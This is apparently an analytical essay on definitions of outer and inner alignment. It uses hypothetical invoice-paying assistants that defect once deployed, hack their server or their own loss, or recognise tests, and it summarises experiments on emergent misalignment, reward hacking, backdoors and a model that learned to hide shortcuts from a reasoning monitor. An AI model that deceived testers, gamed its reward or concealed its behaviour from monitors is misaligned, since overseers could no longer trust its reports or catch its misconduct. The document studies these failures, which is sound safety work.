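The objection is much weaker on the impact reading. Suppose there are 40 possible yes-or-no questions and people will only ever ask a particular model 30 of them. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer the other 10, all with the same loss, and some may be appalling. But nobody will ask those 10, so if the objective rewards harmless answers to the 30, every optimal set of answers is harmless in practice. The same is true of GGH if its owners switch it off before c occurs.

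The list is a harder case on the intent reading, because it isn't trying to do anything in the ordinary sense. Hubinger's method of inferring an objective from behaviour might still assign it one, but the result depends on which behaviour counts. If only the 30 answers count, the list looks like a model with good aims. If the other ten count as well, some lists look hostile, and every training objective that doesn't constrain those ten answers fails.

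So the footnote works best with a notion of alignment that Hubinger didn't choose for this definition. The footnote also makes the verdict hard to use in advance. Nobody knows all the inputs a model will receive until people have stopped using it, so a designer who wants to allow for surprises will end up considering the inputs it could receive, as Ngo suggested.

### Lava in the gridworld

Shah raised a related problem with a gridworld, a simple map of squares that a robot has to cross. The reward gives +100 for stepping on lava, but the training maps contain no lava. Suppose that "infinite data" means infinite data from the training maps, and that we also judge the robot's behaviour there. The reward then looks outer aligned, because its best policies behave well on every training map. If the robot walks into lava whenever it can, it also looks inner aligned, because it is doing exactly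 what the reward favours. Walking into lava therefore doesn't count as a failure of either outer or inner alignment.

The example shows that data enter the definition twice, once for computing the scores and once for judging the behaviour. Say that reaching the goal is worth 10 and each step costs 1. In use, the robot can choose a dry route of six steps, worth 4, or a route of four steps with one square of lava. With +100 for lava, the short route is worth 106. With −100, it is worth −94. The two rewards are identical on the training maps. If we require every optimal policy to behave well, the verdicts are:

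| Maps used for scores | Maps used to judge behaviour | +100 for lava | −100 for lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training | Passes | Passes |
| Training | Deployment | Fails | Fails |
| Deployment | Deployment | Fails | Passes |

Only the bottom row distinguishes the absurd reward from the sensible one.

If infinite data means all possible distributions, showing that an objective is outer aligned requires arguing about every situation that could come up, which Shah thought was "not great". Shah preferred to define outer alignment by behaviour on the training distribution and leave the rest to inner alignment, understood broadly as good, or at least not catastrophic, behaviour in deployment. The lava-walking robot would then be an inner alignment failure.

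This has a practical advantage, because engineers can test behaviour on the training distribution but not in every possible situation. However, it also makes outer alignment a modest achievement. Shah accepted this, seeing outer alignment as one useful way to get good behaviour in deployment, which is what matters in the end. Someone comparing two reward functions before training would want to know which one rewards entering lava, but couldn't find that out from Shah's definition.

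### States that the best policy never reaches

In reinforcement learning, the situations a model encounters depend partly on its actions. A policy can therefore be optimal even if it would take terrible actions in situations it never reaches.

Suppose a warehouse robot starts at a junction. Turning left takes it straight to the delivery point for a reward of 10. Turning right takes it to a loading dock full of people, where it can wait for them to move, for a reward of 5, or push through them, for a reward of 2. The run ends after any of these. The robot has four deterministic policies:

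| At the junction / in the dock | Expected reward from the start | Expected reward with a 1% detour | Expected reward from the dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left / wait | 10 | 9.95 | 5 |
| Left / push | 10 | 9.92 | 2 |
| Right / wait | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Right / push | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The reward is correctly higher for waiting than for pushing people. But a policy that would push people at the dock is still optimal from the starting state, because the robot always turns left and never reaches the dock, so what it would do there doesn't affect its score. If a blocked aisle sends the robot to the dock 1% of the time when it tries to turn left, only the policy of waiting is optimal.

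We could instead require the policy to be optimal in every state, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected total reward from any state. Only the policy of turning left and waiting meets this requirement. With finitely many states and actions and the usual discounting of later rewards, at least one such policy always exists. The two kinds of optimality coincide if the robot has some chance of starting in each state.

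Hubinger's footnote refers to the MDP that the model actually experiences, so it seems closer to optimality from the start. That makes sense for impact alignment, since a robot that never enters the dock pushes nobody. It makes less sense for intent alignment, because a robot that always turns left never shows how it would treat people in the dock, which leaves no evidence for inferring its aims from behaviour.

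Requiring optimality in every state is safer if the designers' model of the warehouse might be wrong. But the reward must then be right even in states that no competent robot would enter, such as the middle of a collision. The requirement also doesn't break genuine ties, so if waiting and pushing both earned 5, both would be optimal in every state.

### Where the objective has no value

All of this assumes the objective gives a score in the situations we care about. Ngo asked Hubinger whether "the actual MDP" meant the one in training or the one in deployment and, if deployment, how that could work when the world keeps changing. Hubinger answered that it meant deployment. He didn't see change as a serious obstacle, because one can include it in a more abstract state. For example, an assistant that fills in tax returns can treat the current year's tax law as part of the state. But Hubinger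 conceded that the original reward function might not be well defined over the whole world, and that at this point outer alignment "starts breaking down as a concept".

This can happen with ordinary objectives. *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective*, a forum post from November 2021, compares several descriptions of the objective on which OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3. In one sense, the best description is predicting the next word assuming that the text is a random sample from the training data set, because this most closely fits what OpenAI did. By the same reasoning, an even better description would leave out any text the model didn't see and weight the rest by how often the model saw it. But both descriptions leave the model's performance undefined on any prompt outside the data set, so the model has no objective to depart from there. They therefore rule out *pseudo-alignment*,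 in which a model fits the objective in training but departs from it elsewhere.

A similar difficulty arises when the reward comes from people. Graders score a chatbot's answers only during training. We can still ask what score they would have given an answer in deployment, but that depends on details that the code computing the reward doesn't specify: who the graders are, how long they would have looked at the answer and whether it could have fooled them.

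The three-input example has the same gap. The correct objective passed because we supposed that a harmful answer on c would be penalized one point. If the people who labelled a and b correctly would have labelled c wrongly, GGH is the only best model over all three inputs and the objective fails. If they would have refused to label c, GGG and GGH tie and the objective fails again. Engineers could run the same training in all three cases, with the same labels and losses, but the objective would meet the unlimited-data condition only in the first, because the result depends on labels that nobody wrote.

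## Deceptive models that score as well as aligned ones

A deceptive model does well in training because it expects doing so to serve a different goal later. For instance, it may expect training to change its goal if it acts on that goal too soon. Whether such a model counts against the objective depends on how it matches an aligned model's score.

Suppose a company trains an AI assistant to pay invoices. An aligned assistant pays each supplier the right amount. Three other assistants get the same training score but want to collect money in an account of their own:

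- The *waiting* assistant pays correctly until it sees a live bank connection, which never occurs in training. Then it diverts money.
- The *hacking* assistant returns the correct list of payments for every possible invoice, but while computing the list it exploits a flaw in the server to make an extra transfer.
- The *suspicious* assistant pays correctly in every possible situation, because no evidence could convince it that the company has stopped testing it.

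Suppose also that the aligned assistant has the best possible score, that the objective would penalise a wrong payment on any input, and that "unlimited data" means every possible input. If the model class contains the aligned assistant and one of the deceptive ones, the verdicts on the objective are:

| Deceptive assistant | All-optima condition on training data | Some-optimum condition | Unlimited-data condition |
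|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Hacking | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Suspicious (impact reading) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Suspicious (intent reading) | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The objective always meets the some-optimum condition, because the aligned assistant always ties for the best score. The choice between intent and impact matters only for the suspicious assistant, which intends to steal but never does. It makes no difference for the waiting and hacking assistants, since both intend to steal and do.

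### Is deception the objective's fault?

In *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, Wentworth applied the argument about imperfect optimisation to deception. If a deceptive model gets the best training score, the objective is misaligned, because a model that behaves badly in use is optimal under it. With perfect optimisation, deception is therefore always an outer alignment failure.

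Wentworth did not think that deceptive optimisers needed a special explanation. If the system were outer aligned, they wouldn't be an issue, and if it weren't, the flaws that made it misaligned would cause problems even without them. For example, a virus that evolved to spread among the rodents of one island may spread poorly on the mainland, although viruses don't plan anything. But the same gap in the data is much more dangerous when a capable model is looking for it. The virus merely does badly in its new environment, while the waiting assistant uses the difference between training and deployment to steal.

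Wentworth's argument holds for the waiting assistant, but it doesn't separate the loss from the training data. The company's rule for scoring payments may be perfectly good even though the training data don't expose the assistant. In the mazes with red exits, engineers could expose the red-seeker by adding blue exits. Adding data is a less reliable remedy for deception, because the waiting assistant will also pay correctly on any new data it recognises as training.

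Hubinger held that "a deceptive model has to defect on some data point". With unlimited data, that point counts towards the score, so the deceptive model is not optimal and the deception does not come from a flaw in the objective. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger therefore classed deception as a failure of objective robustness, and specifically of inner alignment if the model is an optimiser.

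This assumes that the objective gives defection a lower score. Suppose the graders check only that the total paid matches the total owed. The waiting assistant could then pay a fake supplier in place of a real one without losing points, even with unlimited data. It would be optimal, so the objective would fail. But the objective would fail even without deception, because a model that paid the fake supplier from the first day would score just as well. Hubinger's claim is more plausible if it means that deception never makes an otherwise good objective fail.

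Hubinger and Wentworth could agree on everything the waiting assistant does and still disagree about whether missing data is a fault in the objective. Hubinger's verdict is more useful for choosing between loss functions, since gaps in one data set don't count against a good loss. Wentworth's is a better warning to someone deciding whether to use a trained model, because a model with a perfect score on the available data could still be the waiting assistant.

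### A model that never gets its chance

A deceptive model may never get a chance to defect. Suppose the waiting assistant will divert money only from an unreviewed payment of more than £10 million, and the company never makes one. The assistant then correctly handles every invoice it receives. Under Hubinger's footnote, only the data points that a model actually encounters count, so this assistant is optimal.

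On the impact reading, the objective still passes, because the assistant never takes a harmful action. On the intent reading, it fails, because the assistant would steal if it had the opportunity, and deception therefore counts as an outer alignment failure. If the unlimited data instead include every possible input, the assistant loses a point on the £10 million payment, so it is no longer optimal and the objective passes.

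Hubinger could also reply that this assistant's behaviour reveals no bad goal. As with the memorised list of answers, whether that is true depends on which behaviour counts. Hubinger's claim is therefore safe only if every input we use to judge a model's aims also counts towards its score.

Taking "infinite data" to mean training that never ends causes a similar problem. A model that puts off pursuing its original goal until training ends will never pursue it, unless some training input leads it to conclude that training has ended. It can get a perfect score on infinitely many examples while keeping that goal.

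### Ofer's side-channel objection

The hacking assistant comes from an objection by Ofer, a commenter on several of Hubinger's posts. For any model M that is optimal for some loss, we can imagine a model M′ that is identical except that it begins by hacking the operating system. Both models formally give the same output for every input, so M′ is optimal too. Ofer concluded that the only losses that are outer aligned at optimum are those with no optimal model.

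This argument is harder to answer than the earlier one about bad ties, which relied on inputs missing from the data. M and M′ agree on every possible input, so more data can't separate them. Ofer raised the point again when Hubinger argued that deceptive models must defect on some data point, replying that a model could hack the computer that runs it and pursue its own goals while still giving the correct answer.

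Hubinger had no objection to counting such effects as part of the output. If y is the assistant's list of payments, and z and z′ are everything else that M and M′ do to the computer, then the two models have different outputs, (y, z) and (y, z′), so they are different functions.

However, if the loss depends only on y, as the usual losses do, M and M′ still tie and the objective still fails. Designers would need a loss that also penalises bad values of z, which would require describing every acceptable effect the program could have on its computer. So Hubinger's reply rescues the definition, but very few existing losses would meet it if the model class included models that can hack.

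An objective can fail even the some-optimum condition when the model can hack its own score. Hubinger calls such hacking an outer alignment failure in *Is "outer alignment" meant to be applicable in the general case?*, because he argues that the ways to hack a loss are part of its specification. Suppose some invoices are illegible, so the best honest assistant has an average loss of 0.02. An assistant that overwrites its recorded loss with 0 does better. If the recorded number is the real objective, no honest assistant is optimal.

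Two other changes could break the tie between M and M′. Ofer acknowledged that the objection may fail if the loss includes a *regularisation* term, such as a penalty on large parameters. If the hack needs extra machinery inside the network, M′ may score slightly worse than M. But the penalty would favour M′ if it happened to be simpler. Engineers can also restrict the model class, for instance by running the assistant on an isolated computer where it can only return a list. Whether the objective is outer aligned then depends on the computer's security as well as the loss.

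Ofer's other example of what M′ might do was "mind crimes", which roughly means harming minds that exist only inside the model's own computation. This can happen without anything leaving the computer, so the loss could account for it only by scoring every step of the computation as part of the output.

### Identical behaviour, different aims

The suspicious assistant never does anything wrong, so it is aligned on the impact reading and doesn't count against the objective under any of the conditions. The intent reading is more complicated because the answer depends on where the intent is supposed to be.

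Hubinger's first formal definition treated models as functions from inputs to outputs. The aligned assistant and the suspicious one give the same output for every input, so they are the same function. A set of functions can't contain only one of them, and it makes no sense to ask whether the function is honest. To distinguish the two assistants, the model class must consist of programs or networks, which can compute the same function in different ways.

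The definition in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* doesn't separate the aligned assistant from the suspicious one either. Under it, we infer a model's objective from its behaviour, so two models that behave identically have the same objective, and if one is intent aligned, so is the other. Yet the same post calls deception "clearly an intent alignment problem" because a deceptive model is trying to do the wrong thing. The post also assumes that an optimiser's behaviour should reveal its internal goal, which doesn't happen here.

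*Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a later forum post, considers instead counting an agent as intent aligned if the optimal policy for its internal objective, the mesa-objective, would be good for people. The suspicious assistant would then be misaligned, as most people would expect. One commenter agreed that "intent" shouldn't be purely behavioural, but didn't want to limit it to models with an explicit internal objective, since real models may have messier goals.

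But then no objective based only on behaviour could meet the all-optima or unlimited-data condition if the class contained such an assistant, because whenever an aligned model was optimal, its suspicious counterpart would be optimal too. Hubinger's claim that deception is never an outer alignment failure would therefore be false.

A model's aims can affect how it responds to further training even if they have no effect on its present behaviour. Suppose the company later retrains the assistant to be less suspicious of its surroundings. The aligned assistant will go on paying suppliers, while the deceptive one may conclude that the tests are over and start stealing. If nobody will ever change the model, it is reasonable to ignore aims that never affect its behaviour. Otherwise, the possible effects of retraining are a good reason to look for those aims, but not to reject an objective that could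 never have detected them.

An objective could detect deceptive models if it also scored a model's internal reasoning. For example, engineers might reward the assistant for a correct payment only if it made the payment for the right reasons. Computing the objective would then include checking for deception.

### Scoring a policy on everything it might do

*Reframing inner alignment* (davidad, 2022) proposes a way to account for deception in the objective without looking for deceptive thoughts. The plan has two parts, which davidad credits to Wentworth. Designers first find a function J that scores a whole policy π, such that every policy scoring close enough to the maximum is desirable. They then find a policy that scores this high and prove that it does.

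J depends on what π does on every trajectory, including rare ones that never come up in training. In ordinary training, engineers only estimate J from a finite sample. davidad expects a sufficiently capable model to exploit the difference between the estimate and J, often in close to the worst possible way.

Erik Jenner, another alignment researcher, asked whether this meant J had to detect deception. Jenner wrote that, if so, this was a very unusual way to divide the problem, because the designers would have to solve most of what people call inner alignment while specifying the reward.

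In reply, davidad said that J needs no special deception detector. A deceptive policy that is bad must do something bad on some trajectory, and J only has to detect the bad result. The waiting assistant, for instance, gets a low score because on some trajectories it sees a live bank connection and steals. This is Hubinger's argument with trajectories in place of data points. The argument also covers incompetence, which davidad thought could be just as fatal as malice, since a policy that accidentally removed all the oxygen from the atmosphere would still get a terrible score.

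According to davidad, the hard part is "realistically defining the environment". Jenner replied that this is closely related to detecting deception. J has to use some model of the world, and that model might be good enough for most purposes but differ from reality in ways an AI could notice. A policy could then behave well everywhere in the model and still destroy the real world. Jenner thought it hopelessly intractable to define the environment robustly enough to prevent this, and was more optimistic about approaches that don't require it.

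Davidad agreed that such a mismatch would be a real weakness, but a limited one. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the model and in reality. If that distance is 1%, davidad argued, the mismatch can add only about one percentage point to the chance of disaster. For a fixed policy, this follows from the definition, since disaster is an event.

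But the distance depends on the policy. Suppose the clock in the modelled bank always shows whole seconds, while the real clock shows fractions. An assistant that never reads the clock has the same experiences in both worlds, so the distance is zero. An assistant that reads the clock and steals whenever it sees a fraction behaves perfectly in the model but steals every time in reality, so the distance is 100%. The 1% must therefore hold for a policy that looks for differences, and testing ordinary policies may not reveal that it fails to. It must also hold over the whole course of events, because a 1% chance of a mismatch each day can add up to 63% over 100 days.

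One remedy that davidad suggested is to score each policy on its worst result over a set of possible worlds. Whether this works then depends on how close the nearest world in the set is to reality. If the set includes a bank whose clock shows fractions of a second, the thief will score badly under J.

One approach that needs no model of the world is to use a detector that examines the internal structure of networks for signs of deception. davidad argued against relying on this because the search for a policy could produce another network that behaves the same way but whose deception the detector would miss. Jenner argued that an imperfect detector would be enough if it steered training away from the simplest deceptive policies and the next-simplest policy was honest.

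Turner doubted that J would be reliable even with a good model of the world, and thought it extremely probable that some policies could do bad things and still get a good score from J through deception. davidad agreed that this was true for most choices of J, but called any such policy an outer alignment problem. So under this proposal, a deceptive policy that gets the best score counts against the objective, as Wentworth held.

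I think Jenner is right that the proposal moves much of the difficulty of detecting deception into the objective. But it also changes the designers' task from identifying a model's motives, which may not be well defined, to predicting the world accurately enough that a capable model can't find the errors.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Computing J exactly is infeasible, so people would have to test models on some of the possible inputs. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* compares deceptive models with models that have a *backdoor*. An attacker interferes with training, perhaps by replacing a small part of the data, so that the model behaves normally except when it receives a secret trigger, such as a password. Theorists have shown, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no feasible amount of testing can find some kinds of backdoor.

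With unlimited data, a model with a backdoor isn't optimal if the objective penalises the misbehaviour, because the trigger is one of the possible inputs. But this gives engineers no practical way to find the trigger. If it is a random string of 20 lower-case letters, trying every possibility at a billion per second would take more than 600 billion years. We can therefore use the unlimited-data definition to decide whether to blame the objective, but not to decide whether a model that has passed a very large number of tests is safe.

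A deceptive model doesn't need a secret password if it can tell tests from real use, and some current models often suspect that they are in a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an October 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues gave eight models simulated cybersecurity exercises based on 100 scenarios. They measured how often each model attacked outsiders uninvolved in the exercise. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in less than 10%.

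Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or just better at recognising the test.

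None of this shows that the models were deceptive in the sense used here. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, which a model hiding bad intentions from a tester would be unlikely to do. Models also mistake real use for a test. The institute built these exercises after an incident in July in which Mythos 5 attacked real people while stating that they were simulated. A waiting assistant would reveal its intentions if it mistook a test for real use, but would keep paying the invoices if it mistook real use for a test.

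## Experiments in which equal scores hide different behaviour

Many real models, like the imaginary invoice assistants, score alike in training and behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number from which a computer generates the random choices in training. On ordinary test photographs they averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on pixelated ones.

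Even on the ordinary photographs, the copies made different errors, though nearly the same number of them. On average, two copies gave different answers for about 16% of the pictures.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training setup *underspecified* if it could return many different models with similar scores. They distinguish this from cases where the best-scoring model has to be a bad one. For example, doctors often draw on the skin around lesions they think are cancerous, and a classifier trained on such photographs scores best if it uses the ink. That setup fails even the some-optimum condition, because a model that ignores the ink scores worse. An underspecified setup may have a good model among its best, but the scores don't ensure that training returns it.

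### Coins at the end of the level

The scores in the ImageNet experiment were only close, but in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built a case where two policies score exactly the same. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and gets 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the far right in training, so running to the right-hand end earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agents usually ran past it to the end. They missed it slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have, so the coin had some influence.

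On the training levels, this reward meets the some-optimum condition but not the all-optima condition. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough to make the agents collect coins anywhere.

Making two behaviours score differently doesn't always change what training produces, though. In another game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. Langosco and colleagues then trained mice with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner. Going straight to the corner no longer earned the best possible reward, but the mice kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

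A third game shows that the network itself can determine which of two equally rewarded goals an agent pursues. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, with a reward that did not favour colour over shape. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

### What a training run can prove

We can show that the tie in CoinRun is exact by working out the reward each policy would get, without training anything. The trained agents sometimes died or got stuck, so they weren't optimal. The 50 image classifiers weren't optimal either, since a model that labelled every photograph correctly would beat them all.

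No ordinary training run reaches the exact optimum, so we can't tell from measured scores alone whether an objective meets either condition. The scores can show that models tie or nearly tie at the level training reaches. To show that an objective fails the all-optima condition, we must also argue that some misaligned model is optimal, as we can for CoinRun. To show that it fails the some-optimum condition, we must argue that every aligned model scores below the optimum, including models that no run has produced.

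Good results prove even less. If one run in 20 produced a misaligned model, 50 runs would still all be good about 8% of the time. Those runs would also provide no evidence about optimal models that this training method never finds. Experiments are much better evidence about the condition T(L) ∈ A, which concerns only the model that a particular method selects.

### Bad medical advice

Two solutions can appear to score equally when they do not. The forum post *narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy* describes a language model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, and it also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions unrelated to medicine. Researchers call this spread *emergent misalignment*.

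The authors wanted to know why the model hadn't learned only the narrow task. They trained a new model with a Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty for departing from the original model's answers on other subjects. The new model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, so a narrow solution exists.

But the general solution had a lower loss on the medical examples. It also needed a smaller change to the weights, and random noise in the weights damaged it less. When training continued without the penalty, the narrow models became generally misaligned.

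Surprisingly, a model that behaves badly on everything fits bad medical advice better than one that behaves badly only on medical questions. One author suggested in the comments, only as a possibility, that a narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and that its cross-entropy loss rises sharply when it fails to. For example, a model that always gives the expected answer a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A model that gives it 0.6 on 95% of the questions, but only 0.001 on the 5% that it fails to recognise as medical, has an average loss of 0.83, although it does better on nearly every question. A commenter doubted that a good language model would often make this mistake.

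If we count the narrow model as the wanted one, whether the objective meets the some-optimum condition depends on the model class. Among all functions, a narrow model that never misjudged the subject would tie with the general one, so the objective would meet the condition. But of the solutions actually found, the narrow one scores worse than the general one.

More varied data didn't easily fix the problem either. The authors mixed in good advice on other subjects, which should favour the narrow model, but the model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. With 12 good examples for each bad one, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

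Models don't always learn the general solution. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment at Anthropic, in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of the company's model Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, which they named Hacker Opus, cheated readily on graded tasks. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, it was no worse than the ordinary model. It would help with a terrorist plot only if the prompt told it that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. Training on bad behaviour therefore spread to everything in one case and only to other graded tasks in the other, and nobody could have predicted which from the training scores.

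### The same answers with a different prompt

Engineers can change the behaviour a model learns by changing the training prompts while keeping the answers the same. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen 2 on solutions to programming problems. Every solution cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one test shown in the prompt. In some runs, they added an instruction to each training prompt asking for code that would pass only that test, then left it out when they tested the models. Models trained with the instruction cheated less and solved more problems properly than models trained on the same solutions without it. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems than it had before training.

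The loss function and the solutions were the same in both cases, but a loss also depends on the inputs. Three idealised models show what the instruction changes:

| Model | Loss on plain prompts | Loss on prompts that ask for cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Always cheats | Lowest | Lowest |
| Cheats only when asked | Higher | Lowest |
| Never cheats | Higher | Higher |

If we count a model that cheats only on request as aligned, the objective with plain prompts fails both conditions, because only a model that cheats unasked can be optimal. With the instruction, the objective passes the some-optimum condition but still fails the all-optima condition. This is a real improvement, and only the some-optimum condition reflects it. But that condition doesn't explain why training tends to produce the better of the two tied models.

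In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals too. When the training prompts included the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they included a sentence about capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

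Tan and colleagues think the sentence makes the Spanish less surprising. If the prompt already leads the model to expect Spanish, learning to speak it all the time would barely reduce the loss, so training would do little to change the model's general habits. To test this, they taught a smaller model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and a character called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on such an association prevented the habit only if the model had already learned the association. Wichers and colleagues similarly found that, in four of their five cases, the instructions that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training were also the best at preventing it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

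Which of the tied models training produces can still depend on very small details. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model to praise a user's solution to a maths problem and then work through the problem. The user's solution was always correct during training, so a model that checks the solution and a model that agrees with everything could give identical responses. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts made the model less likely to agree with wrong solutions later. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

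The technique also does not determine how the model responds to every prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with a prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. Training with this prompt reduces emergent misalignment in the standard tests, but the models still gave misaligned answers under some other system prompts, including a harmless one.

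### Perfect labels and more cheating

A change of prompt can also make a model's behaviour worse. Ariana Azarbal and colleagues showed this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, using programming problems in which one visible test was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong one as a special case. They told GPT-4o-mini to make sure it passed the tests even if that meant cheating, and it cheated 28% of the time. They then threw away every solution that cheated, checked the rest, and kept 146 honest ones.

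Training on these honest solutions with the original prompt reduced cheating, but training on them with the encouragement to cheat removed from the prompt increased cheating on new problems of exactly the same kind. More data from the same distribution therefore would not obviously have helped, and wrong labels can't explain the increase.

The likely cause is the written reasoning that came with the solutions. Half of it mentioned the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. One example included the idea of working around the incorrect test but still gave the correct program. Since no prompt accounted for this reasoning, the model seems to have learned to produce it unprompted, and sometimes to act on it.

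The labels are therefore "perfect" only for the final programs. The loss also measured how well the model predicted the reasoning, so an honest model that never thought about cheating would have had a slightly higher loss on these examples. If we score only the programs, that model ties with one that considers cheating and decides against it. Training on the programs without the reasoning would be a good test of this explanation, and Azarbal agreed with commenters who suggested it.

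The effect also depends on the model being trained. After training on the same 146 solutions with the changed prompt, GPT-4o cheated more than it had before training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. All three cheated more than they did after training with the original prompt. Azarbal has also described a beneficial use of the swap, in which engineers generate answers with a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then train on them with a more permissive one.

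### The starting model

Which solution wins can depend on what the model was already inclined to do. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove a simple version of this. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, where wᵢ is the probability of using policy i, and let training adjust only those probabilities. Write r* for the best policy's average reward and r̄ for the mixture's. If policies i and j tie for best, their relative odds change at the rate

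d/dt log(wᵢ/wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − r̄)

This is positive if policy i starts out more likely and the mixture isn't yet optimal. A small lead therefore grows as long as training can still improve the mixture.

Suppose a model starts with a 30% chance of using an honest policy, a 10% chance of using one that is honest only in training, and a 60% chance of using a useless one. The first two always score 1 point and the third scores 0. By the time the useless policy has fallen to 1%, the honest policy has risen to 95% and the one that is honest only in training has fallen to 4%. If the first two starting chances are swapped and the objective stays the same, the policy that is honest only in training reaches 95% instead.

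Barzdukas and colleagues also tried this on a real model, Google's small Gemma 3. They taught it to answer as one of two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. At first the model used each character about half the time. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, it always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B.

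Alice ties with a third policy that answers both kinds of question equally well. Bob scores lower because he earns nothing on questions labelled A. The network can surely implement the third policy, since the original Gemma had no reason to refuse either label and got 65% right. But training didn't find this good policy from a starting point that contained only Alice and Bob.

When rewards are random, every model is exactly optimal, as under the constant objective. Training still changes the weights, unlike with a reward that is always zero, because some answers in any one run get higher rewards by chance. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two versions of the language model OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later. Both received the same stored answers and the same random rewards for 500 updates, and the experimenters repeated this 16 times.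 The later version improved more on average, and its results varied more. Neither the reward nor the data can explain why the two versions changed differently.

This supports Turner's view that an objective's effect depends on the model it trains. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework to help explain such effects by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

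### Fewer shortcuts or fewer mentions

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google came across a tie of this kind by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, so a model could avoid it by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them. The run was not part of any model that Google released.

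Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

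These figures suggest roughly that, if shortcuts increased in line with the features associated with them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, and those it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who monitored only the hacking words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacks, but not that it caused the extra shortcuts, which could have come from ordinary training on tasks that reward them.

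To apply the definitions, imagine that a program earns 1 point for passing its tests and loses 1 point if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. Some tasks have an honest solution, and others, like the problems with a wrong test, don't:

| Policy | Honest solution exists | No honest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 1 | 0 |
| Takes shortcuts and mentions them | 0 | 0 |
| Takes shortcuts silently | 1 | 1 |

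If every task has an honest solution, the honest policy and the silent one get the same score, so the objective meets the some-optimum condition but fails the all-optima condition. Unlimited data doesn't help, because the silent policy gets full marks on every task. If even a few tasks have no honest solution, the silent policy scores higher, and the objective fails the some-optimum condition too.

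Without the penalty, the policy that mentions its shortcuts would also score 1 on every task. With or without the penalty, the some-optimum condition holds exactly when every task has an honest solution, and the all-optima condition fails regardless. So neither condition reflects the penalty's effect, which was to remove from the optima the one bad policy that a monitor could easily catch.

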